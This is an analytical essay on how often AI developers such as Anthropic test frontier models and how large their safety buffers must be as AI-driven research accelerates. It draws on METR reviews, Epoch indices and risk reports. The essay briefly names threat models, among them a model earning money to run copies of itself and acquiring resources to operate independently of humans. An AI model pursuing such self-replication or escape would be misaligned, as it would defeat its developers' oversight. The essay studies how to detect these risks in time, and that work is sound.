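Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* measures the jump in cybersecurity by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in software). Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Anthropic's models also jumped on an index of general ability, according to an analysis titled *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Its opening gives a more cautious estimate of half a year's progress in those two months.

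Anthropic used its own index to compare the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. It found that the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on the method used, and attributed the speedup to human research. The size of the speedup matters more for a buffer than its cause, and the high estimate is more than twice the low one.

Whether a sixfold buffer would have absorbed a seven-month lead depends on the rate of progress. At the ninefold annual growth in the example from Anthropic's 2026 policy, seven months of progress is a 3.6-fold rise, which is within the buffer. At the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic estimated in 2024, the rise is about eightfold, which exceeds it. This conversion is crude, because a lead on a cybersecurity index is not the same as a rise in effective compute. The buffer also had to cover ordinary progress in addition to the lead.

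How much a model's abilities grow between tests depends on when the developer tests. Outsiders see a jump when they compare one release with the next, but the model gained its abilities over weeks or months of training. A developer that tests after every fourfold rise, including during training, can detect the increase partway through, provided the unfinished model already shows the ability, while one that waits for a release sees the whole increase at once. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and testing only at release makes more of the increase unexpected.

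A large jump in capability also makes the remaining buffer harder to measure. Most existing benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had trouble determining its score on the index. Anthropic had similar difficulty assessing the later Mythos 5 for biological and chemical weapons risk. It decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's report, points out that by August 2026 Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. A saturated test still shows that a model has reached the warning level, but its score gives little indication of how much of the buffer remains.

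Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index, which he reckons is about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work. If he is right, a developer that tracked only the general index would have thought its safety buffer for research automation had barely shrunk. Mythos 5 also scored lower on this test than the earlier Mythos Preview, so newer models don't always do better.

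### Margins stated in months

An evaluator can state the margin as a period of time instead of using effective compute. METR did this for OpenAI in 2025, when it began to assess models that OpenAI might soon develop as well as the model being evaluated, starting with GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as a big step forward, but adds that extending the approach to rapidly improving models will take considerable work.

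For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the margin was six months. METR concluded that if trends held, further development by OpenAI over that period would carry a low risk that AI would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise set off very rapid progress, and a low risk that a model would acquire and defend the resources to run independently of humans.

To reach this conclusion, METR first checked that the new model was on trend. It then estimated how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, repeating the calculation on many random resamples of its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. Because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally for some time, METR moved the starting point back 60 days. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting range, which gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most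 other reasonable methods would give an upper limit below 20 hours.

METR then asked whether a model with a 20-hour horizon could cause either outcome, and judged this unlikely. In at least some areas of programming, checking and correcting AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time an engineer would need to write it. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require agents that needed almost no supervision, but METR expected agents at this level to fail more than one in five day-long tasks. It had also found that agents did worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. This gap served as a second buffer, because METR could treat benchmark results as a rough upper limit on the agents' real-world abilities.

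A margin in months has a major advantage over a score described as "sufficiently far" below a threshold, because readers can tell when the conclusion will expire. METR's conclusion, for example, would need replacing by about May 2026. METR also showed how it made the projection, so a reader who expects faster growth can redo it.

However, the conclusion held only if there was no major algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation, which are among the events a buffer is most needed for. Mythos Preview appeared near the end of the six months. It did not contradict METR's conclusion about OpenAI, because it came from Anthropic, but it showed how far a leading developer could depart from the trend in such a period. METR said it hoped to work with developers to catch breaks in the trend early.

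METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify, including that the model's abilities were consistent with the growth in its effective compute and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. The tests were also approaching their limit. To estimate the longest horizon its tasks could measure, METR imagined an agent that matched the best existing model on every task, and got about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The worst-case projection for April fell between those two figures, so METR might have needed harder tasks to confirm it if it had come true.

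### Arguing that a model is far from dangerous

A developer can also use a margin in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the simplest kind, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, the developer claims that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if someone removed every restriction on it. Here, a "margin of safety" means that the system is far from having the dangerous ability. If it can carry out only an easy version of a cyberattack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and a real attack.

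This margin has no standard unit, and two testers could disagree about how far apart two tasks are. But a rough estimate is often enough when the margin is large. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Showing that the margin is large enough becomes difficult as models improve, because the developer has to show that new scaffolding and further training won't close the remaining gap while the model is in use.

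A developer can monitor a model after release and withdraw it if someone finds a way to make it dangerous, instead of proving in advance that the gap is wide enough. Clymer and colleagues point out that this works only if the weights are secure. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, the developer cannot take the model back. An open model therefore needs a larger buffer than one that stays on the developer's servers, even if the two get identical test scores.

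Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments, which claim that a system is too weak to do harm, can be strong, but only for a limited time. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list, such as earning money online and using it to run more copies of itself. Its developer would then have to show instead that safeguards could contain the system.

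## What faster progress does to intervals and buffers

Faster progress uses up a safety buffer sooner but does not shorten the tests. A simple calculation gives the approximate acceleration at which a testing schedule fails.

The examples use the fourfold trigger and sixfold buffer from Anthropic's 2023 policy purely as illustrations, since its current policy has neither.

### Four rates of growth

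Let G be the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. Growth compounds, so after t years effective compute has risen by a factor of G^t, and a k-fold rise takes

ln k / ln G years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. At G = 9, a fourfold rise takes 1.386 / 2.197 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

The ninefold figure comes from a footnote in the current policy, in which Anthropic imagines training computation and algorithmic efficiency each improving threefold in a year. The footnote defines double the rate of progress as two baseline years of progress in one year. Two baseline years multiply to 81 (9 × 9), so a doubled pace means G = 81 rather than 18.

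In the scenario that most concerns Anthropic, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026), automated AI research compounds and effective compute grows by a factor of 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. A doubled pace of progress is only a "potential early warning" of this, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in his commentary.

If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a year of faster progress can be measured by how many years of ordinary progress fit into it. Effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold a year, so a thousandfold rise equals about 3.1 years of ordinary progress, and a ten-billionfold rise equals about 10.5.

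| | Baseline | Doubled pace | Compounding, low end | Compounding, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in a year (G) | 9× | 81× | 1,000× | 10 billion× |
| Time for a fourfold rise | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | 73 days | 22 days |
| Growth in six months | 3× | 9× | about 32× | 100,000× |
| Time to use up a sixfold buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 95 days | 28 days |

At the baseline pace, a developer that tests every six months has a threefold rise between tests, half of what a sixfold buffer allows. At double that pace, the rise is ninefold and exceeds the buffer about a month before the next test.

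### Adding the time a test takes

The table assumes instant results. In practice, the developer usually keeps improving its models while testers work. If a test takes D years from when testers receive a checkpoint to when they report, effective compute grows by a further factor of G^D in that time.

Testers may also have underestimated the model. Let e be the elicitation gap, the factor in effective compute by which the model's real ability exceeds what they elicited. If elicitation was perfect, e = 1.

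The buffer has to cover the worst case, in which the last tested model scored just below the alarm. Under a compute trigger, effective compute can rise k-fold before the next test starts and by G^D while it runs. So the buffer must exceed

k × G^D × e.

Under a calendar trigger, the developer starts a new test after a fixed interval I, however much the model has improved. The buffer must then exceed

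G^(I + D) × e.

The next table gives the smallest adequate buffer if tests take one month and fully elicit the model's capabilities. One month is about how long Anthropic hoped to need for testing under version 2.2 of its policy.

| Rule for starting a test | Baseline | Doubled pace | Compounding, low end | Compounding, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a fourfold rise | 4.8× | 5.8× | 7.1× | 27× |
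| Every three months | 2.1× | 4.3× | 10× | about 2,200× |
| Every six months | 3.6× | 13× | 56× | about 680,000× |

With the fourfold trigger, a sixfold buffer is barely large enough if the pace of progress doubles, and is too small if progress is much faster than that. In the worst case at the baseline pace, results arrive 37 days before the model crosses the capability threshold. At double the pace, they arrive about three days before, which leaves almost no time to put safeguards in place. At the low end of the compounding range, they arrive nine days after the crossing.

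The break-even point is 1.5-fold growth in one month, which is what remains of the sixfold buffer after a fourfold rise (6 ÷ 4). That equals about 130-fold growth a year (1.5 to the twelfth power), or 2.2 times the baseline pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which includes the break-even point.

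These results leave almost no margin for weak elicitation. With a one-month test, a sixfold buffer can absorb an elicitation gap of a factor of 1.25 at the baseline pace, but only 1.04 at double that pace. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed would produce gains larger than either figure on the tasks they suit.

The formulas describe the worst case, in which the last model to pass scored just below the alarm level. Suppose instead that a model is equally likely to reach the alarm level at any point between two tests. A developer with the fourfold trigger and a sixfold buffer would then learn of the crossing too late about 12% of the time at the low end of the compounding range. With tests every six months, the developer would learn too late about 35% of the time at a doubled pace and 65% at the low end of the compounding range.

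At the high end, effective compute grows 6.8-fold during a one-month test, so even a model that had only just reached the alarm level when the test began would cross the threshold before the results came in. The tests would also overlap, because a fourfold rise takes 22 days and a test takes 30. If the same staff had to finish one test before starting another, the interval between tests would lengthen to a month, and the smallest adequate buffer would rise from 27-fold to 46-fold.

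A developer that wanted to keep its sixfold buffer could test more often or finish each test faster. Faster tests become the better choice when progress is rapid. Testing after every twofold rise instead of every fourfold one halves the required buffer at any speed, to 2.4 at the baseline and about 14 at the high end. Cutting the test from a month to a week lowers the requirement only from 4.8 to 4.2 at the baseline, but from 27 to 6.2 at the high end.

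### Compute triggers and calendar triggers

Under a compute trigger, if progress doubles in speed, the fourfold rise arrives in half the time and the developer has to test twice as often. The required buffer grows only in the part that covers the test itself. Under a calendar trigger, the buffer also has to cover the extra growth over the whole interval between tests, which is why the six-month row of the table rises so steeply.

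If tests are six months apart and each takes a month, a sixfold buffer fails when growth reaches about 22-fold a year, only 1.4 times the baseline pace. Anthropic never combined a six-month interval with a sixfold buffer. A three-month interval does much better, requiring a smaller buffer than the fourfold trigger until growth reaches 256-fold a year, about two and a half times the baseline pace. The usual objection to calendar rules, that they ignore acceleration, is therefore weak when the interval is short and the acceleration is moderate.

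The compute trigger's advantage also depends on counting algorithmic gains promptly. In Anthropic's illustration, training computation alone grows threefold a year, so a developer that tracked only computation would wait 15 months for a fourfold rise. By then, effective compute would have grown 16-fold at the baseline pace, or 256-fold if better algorithms had doubled the overall pace while computation grew as before.

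A more likely mistake is to include algorithmic progress but use last year's estimate of it. At the doubled pace, total growth is 81-fold a year, so if computation still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold. A developer that still assumed a threefold improvement in algorithms would calculate ninefold total growth and schedule its next test after 7.6 months. By then the real rise would be 16-fold, and a buffer would have to exceed 23-fold to also cover growth during the test. The tests would come at fixed intervals, as under a calendar trigger, even though the developer believed it was following a compute trigger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy avoided this mistake by relying on the new model's own test scores.

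That method relied on the time limit to account for post-training gains, which works while post-training improves at a familiar speed. Suppose that AI speeds up post-training so much that the true pace of progress doubles, while the effective compute of pretrained models continues to grow ninefold a year. The compute trigger would still require testing only after 7.6 months. The six-month limit would require it sooner, but effective compute, including post-training gains, would rise 13-fold by the time the results arrived, exceeding a sixfold buffer. With a three-month limit, the rise would be 4.3-fold, which is within the buffer.

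So the calendar trigger is most needed for progress that the compute measure misses, which is also where it is least suited to acceleration. One fix is to shorten the time limit in proportion to the pace of progress, from six months to three if the pace doubles. That requires measuring the pace, including the contribution of post-training, for which Anthropic had no metric. Without one, the practical choice is a fixed interval short enough for a faster pace than the developer expects, though this means some unnecessary tests if progress stays slow.

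The same arithmetic applies to publication delays. Seven months can pass before a new model appears in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In that time, effective compute grows 3.6-fold at the baseline pace and 13-fold at twice that pace. Mowshowitz says the August report covered events only up to July 15, a delay he thinks would have seemed fine a year earlier.

### How much automation would break a buffer

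Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling an input, such as researchers' productivity, does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A report that AI has made a company's researchers twice as productive therefore does not mean that G has risen from 9 to 81.

Researchers improve algorithms, which are only one of the two factors in effective compute; the other is training computation. If training computation grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to more than double in speed to double the overall pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates that it would have to speed up 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. Anthropic's illustration gives exactly 3, since a 27-fold improvement is three years of threefold annual improvements.

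Researchers also need computation to try out their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, and gives labor and computation for experiments equal weight, so the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of computation. With computation unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times as much research labor. Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI has contributed, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine times.

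Her model can also be run in reverse to find how much automation a testing schedule can handle. If AI doubles researchers' effective labor, algorithmic progress speeds up by about 1.4 times (the square root of 2). In Anthropic's illustration, G then rises from 9 to about 14. The fourfold trigger with a one-month test would need a buffer of 5.0, up from 4.8, so the sixfold buffer would still be easily large enough. It would hold until AI had multiplied research labor by about twelve. With tests every six months, the same buffer would fail at a multiple of about three.

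Both figures probably understate how much automation is needed over a longer period. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Before automation, hiring and growth in computation were enough to offset this. At a faster pace, the easy improvements run out sooner, and AI has to multiply labor by more and more to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra roughly guesses that sustaining a doubled pace after several months requires multiplying labor about tenfold, though she says the number could be substantially higher or lower.

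Weighting labor and computation equally is a convenient assumption, and the breaking points depend heavily on it. If labor mattered more, a smaller productivity gain would break the buffer. Developers can't safely infer G from a staff survey, but a modest productivity gain is not by itself evidence that their buffers have failed.

### When the pace rises between two tests

So far G has stayed constant within each interval. In a feedback loop, G would rise during the interval because each better model would speed up work on the next. The growth over an interval depends on the average of ln G during it, so a developer that measures G at the start would underestimate that growth.

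Suppose progress starts at the baseline and speeds up steadily, so that after six months it is twice as fast and still accelerating. A developer that assumed constant ninefold growth a year would expect a threefold rise in those six months, but the actual rise would be 5.2-fold. After another month of testing, the total rise would be 7.6-fold instead of the 3.6-fold the developer had planned for, which would exceed a sixfold buffer.

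The fourfold trigger works better in this scenario. It fires after 5.3 months rather than 7.6, and the model has improved by a factor of about 5.7 by the time the results come in. The trigger responds to growth that has already happened, so nobody has to predict the acceleration before the test starts. But the developer still has to guess how fast the model will improve during the test.

If progress accelerates during the year, yearly growth figures also understate how fast effective compute grows near the end. If progress began at the baseline rate and accelerated steadily so that effective compute rose a thousandfold over the year, it would grow about 1.2-fold in the first month and 2.5-fold in the last. By then, a developer using the fourfold trigger would need a buffer of about 10, compared with 7.1 under constant growth. Its experience over the previous eleven months would also suggest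 that a smaller buffer was enough.

A developer could tighten its rules when it sees progress speeding up. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research organization Forethought, proposes a warning sign for this. It sets the danger level at AI that could triple the pace of software progress, so that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability would halve every four months, for example, instead of every 12. The warning sign is a doubling of the software pace that is plausibly due to AI, such as three years' worth of progress in 18 months. Forethought concedes that if progress accelerates very suddenly, little time will separate the doubling from the tripling and the warning won't be effective, so it adds a second warning based on how many research tasks AI can do by itself.

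Forethought measures software progress alone, while Anthropic's early warning is a doubling in the pace of overall progress. With threefold growth in computation, the overall pace doubles only when software progresses three times as fast, which is about Forethought's danger level. Forethought's own warning is a doubled software pace, which corresponds to 27-fold total growth, or 1.5 times the baseline overall pace. The fourfold trigger with a sixfold buffer would still work at that pace, but by the time Anthropic's warning went off, the same buffer would have about three days left in the worst case.

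### Errors in the model and which way they push

The formulas measure growth in effective compute, which tracks dangerous ability only if every doubling brings the same improvement. If an ability rises more steeply than that near the threshold, a buffer based on earlier scores will be shorter than the developer thinks. This can happen with long tasks, where success can rise steeply once a model becomes reliable at each step. If the ability levels off instead, the developer will add safeguards or pause earlier than it needed to.

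A single growth rate also hides differences in how fast abilities improve. If a developer concentrates on making models better at AI research, the formulas overstate its buffer for research automation and may understate its buffer for biological weapons.

Real progress is also uneven. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found a half-year jump with Mythos Preview. At the baseline rate of ninefold a year, that jump is a threefold rise in two months, which would be 729-fold growth if it continued for a year. If a one-month test had coincided with half of the jump, a developer using the fourfold trigger would have needed a buffer of 6.9, even though the long-run average had not changed. Jumps are worse if the developer checks only finished models. A model at 3.9 times the last tested version would not require a test, and a successor three times better would be at 11.7 times. Quiet periods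 between jumps are safer than the formulas suggest, but they don't compensate for a jump that uses up the whole buffer.

Overestimating gains in algorithmic efficiency leads developers to test too early, which wastes staff time. Underestimating them is dangerous because it delays tests, and developers can easily do so when they try out new methods in small training runs. In Epoch AI's Transformer example, the small run understated the gain by a factor of about four, as much as the fourfold increase that triggers a test.

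Assuming that tests take the same time however fast research becomes probably makes the results too pessimistic. If AI sped up testing as much as it sped up research, D would halve whenever the pace doubled, and G^D would stay at 1.2. The fourfold trigger would then need a buffer of 4.8 at every rate in the table. Automated tests might speed up nearly that much, but trials with human participants could not. A developer could also stop improving its models during a test, and then the buffer would have to cover only the fourfold rise and the elicitation gap.

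The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Ninefold growth is an example in a footnote rather than a measurement, and Anthropic's informal estimate in 2024 was 35-fold. At that rate, the fourfold trigger with a one-month test needs a buffer of 5.4 before any acceleration. Doubling the pace of progress would raise growth to 1,225-fold a year, beyond the low end of the compounding range, and the required buffer to 7.2, so the sixfold buffer is enough for a doubling only if ordinary progress was slow.

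## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how soon a developer could tell

A developer can respond to faster progress by testing more often or widening its buffer, but only if it notices the change. If the pace doubles, a sixfold buffer lasts about five months. The most direct measures of models' abilities take several months to show that the pace has doubled. Quicker measures track how much work a company gives its models, which is only loosely related to how fast the models improve.

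### Task length and capability indices

In Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that AI progress is accelerating. Part of their public evidence is that METR's time horizon for software tasks now doubles roughly every four months instead of every seven, which is about 1.75 times as fast.

Their own examples suggest that AI was not the original cause of the fast growth. Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. These figures imply a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three models from one company are too few to show that growth slowed. But growth was already fast in the first year, and for most of that year Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code.

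A change of pace also takes time to show up in time horizons. If progress doubled in speed, so that the horizon doubled every two months instead of every four, it would take four months for the newest model's horizon to be twice as long as the old trend predicted. A twofold gap is within METR's margin of error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although comparisons between models are more precise. In those four months, effective compute would grow 4.3-fold, enough to use up most of a sixfold buffer. Smaller changes take even longer to see. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, the horizon would take more than nine months to reach twice the old trend's prediction.

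The measure was also approaching its upper limit by the spring of 2026. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks.

Capability indices combine many benchmarks, so they depend less on any one set of tasks. Anthropic plots its models on its own index and extends the trend line from the older models. According to Mowshowitz's description of its August 2026 report, Opus was on that line and Mythos was several months ahead of it.

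A point above the trend line may be a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and only later models show which. Anthropic's estimates of its pace of progress after Mythos Preview varied too widely to settle whether the pace had doubled. The unreleased Model 2 did not bring as large a jump, which suggests that Mythos Preview's was a one-off, but Anthropic had this evidence only after building Model 2.

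### Code output and staff estimates

A company can check its own code records at any time, so it can see a change in working habits within weeks. In May 2026, Anthropic found that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the records miss some of Claude's work and other software generated part of the rest.

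In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on them, so counting them as four years of saved labor exaggerates how much sooner the next model will arrive.

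Anthropic's staff gave a lower estimate. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded extra work they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

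Neither figure measures the rate of AI progress. In Cotra's simple model, four times the labor doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, which makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast if training computation grows no faster than before. Under the same assumptions, even if Anthropic's eightfold figure were a true gain in labor, overall progress would be only about 1.9 times as fast.

A sharp rise in either of these measures is a reason to expect faster progress before any index can show it, because more research labor now should lead to better models some months later.

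### Tests of research ability

Tests of research skills show more directly than code counts whether AI progress has sped up, and a developer can run them on a model it hasn't released. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't represent a speedup in real training. The comparison with people is still fair because they get the same task.

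Anthropic has also tested Claude on whole projects. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

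Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. This comparison favors the models because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher went wrong. In a repeat of the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

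In August 2026, Anthropic introduced CoBench, an internal benchmark made from problems its staff had already solved. A model's score is the share of problems whose root cause it finds. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 scored 62.8%, which Mowshowitz calls remarkably high.

Nobody can check the 85% mark yet, because there is no such model to test. CoBench also measures only diagnosis, while a researcher has to decide which problems are worth diagnosing. Anthropic left out the tasks that Mythos Preview already did reliably. This leaves room to measure better models, but it lowers Mythos Preview's score, so some of Model 2's eight-point lead may come from the selection of tasks.

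### The survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 Risk Report, before it had CoBench, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and said Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the necessary work. Models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so it based this conclusion mainly on the opinions of 16 employees it surveyed.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the employee survey could not support the conclusion drawn from it. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

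Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. The survey's wording may also have biased it, because the form listed abilities that "we don't expect to see".

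METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress could accelerate enormously even with people still setting the direction. A model that can't fully automate research could therefore still speed up progress enough to make a testing schedule too slow.

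METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but much of it could only be gathered long after the release. METR started its review on March 6, delivered it on April 27, and published a summary on May 8. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

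METR expected Anthropic to correct its report by disclosing the missing answer and specifying that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. These corrections resolved two of METR's objections, but the small sample, the coarse answers and the gap in the argument remained. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report indicators that move earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the inputs to AI research.

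### From August to October 2026

By August the rating had risen from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do automated research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace. This conclusion now mattered more, but the company held it with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

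Mowshowitz finds it hard to reconcile the straight line on Anthropic's index with how much AI now contributes to the work. One possible explanation, which he thinks is a stretch, is that progress is getting harder and AI's help is offsetting the added difficulty, so Anthropic's models keep improving at the usual rate.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on internal research as in line with current trends. Anthropic added that METR's testing was consistent with its low rating. The following month, METR gave a higher estimate of about twice the company's earlier pace.

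Progress may have sped up between July, when the August report's coverage ended, and October, but it may not have. A true pace of 1.7 times the earlier one would fit both Anthropic's statement and METR's interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also compared its pace with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared it with the company's own past pace.

### The doubling threshold

Under its policy, Anthropic will treat its automated-research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation.

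The pace of progress counts as dramatic only if it is double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and double the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computation, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

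This wording dates from July 2026, three months after an earlier revision. Anthropic had been discussing what to do if AI greatly sped up research but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed because other sources of progress were running out. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, reasoning that if the two effects kept canceling out, the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, but concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

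Anthropic's threshold compares progress with the fastest past pace, which can delay detection considerably. Task length illustrates this, although the threshold refers to capabilities overall. If task length ordinarily doubles every seven months, the threshold would be a doubling every three and a half months, only slightly faster than the recent trend of four months. If the recent trend counts as the fastest extended progress without much help from AI, the threshold would instead be a doubling every two months. Whether it counts depends on when AI's help became significant, which Anthropic has to judge.

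A higher threshold for recognizing acceleration could delay a developer's response long enough for progress to exceed its safety buffer. Suppose progress starts at the baseline pace and accelerates steadily, reaching double that pace after six months and triple after a year. If the fastest past pace was 1.5 times the baseline, Anthropic's threshold is triple the baseline, and Anthropic would recognize the acceleration six months later than if its threshold were double the baseline. In those six months, effective compute would grow almost sixteenfold, far more than a sixfold buffer allows.

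The higher bar gives Anthropic fewer false alarms. With a lower bar, a company whose progress comes in bursts would sometimes appear to have doubled its pace when it had only returned to an earlier fast stretch. The three-generation rule partly offsets the higher bar by preventing a single leap, such as Mythos Preview, from setting the record pace that later progress has to double.

The rule defines the past pace but does not require the new acceleration to last three generations, and Anthropic can also act when it only expects a doubling. Staff who want a like-for-like comparison may still wait for three generations. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had followed by April. If each counts as a generation, which the policy does not specify, three generations took about five months, roughly as long as a sixfold buffer lasts at a doubled pace.

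Anthropic's decision about constant progress makes sense for scheduling tests, because only actual improvement in the models uses up a safety buffer. But a developer would have more warning of a speedup if it tracked AI's contribution to progress separately. That contribution can grow for months while the overall pace looks normal, because everything else is slowing down. Progress speeds up once the growth in AI's contribution outweighs that slowdown.

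Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding consequences. More frequent testing would be a suitable consequence. A false alarm would then take up only some staff time, so the developer could act on rough evidence such as staff surveys. It could keep the stricter standard for declaring that dramatic acceleration had begun, since that declaration brings heavier duties, including outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report.

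Mowshowitz doubts that the exact wording will matter much. He expects that Anthropic would change or work around a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would treat an obviously dangerous model as over the line even if it technically wasn't. He would rather companies honored their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter, because commitments are meant to prevent rationalization under pressure.

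### Whether the acceleration will continue

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast's reliability depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

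Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave Axios a slower forecast in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), putting the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. A straight line through the CoBench scores of Mythos Preview and Model 2 would reach 85% in spring or summer 2027, but two points are weak evidence for a trend, and the choice of tasks may have exaggerated the difference between the scores.

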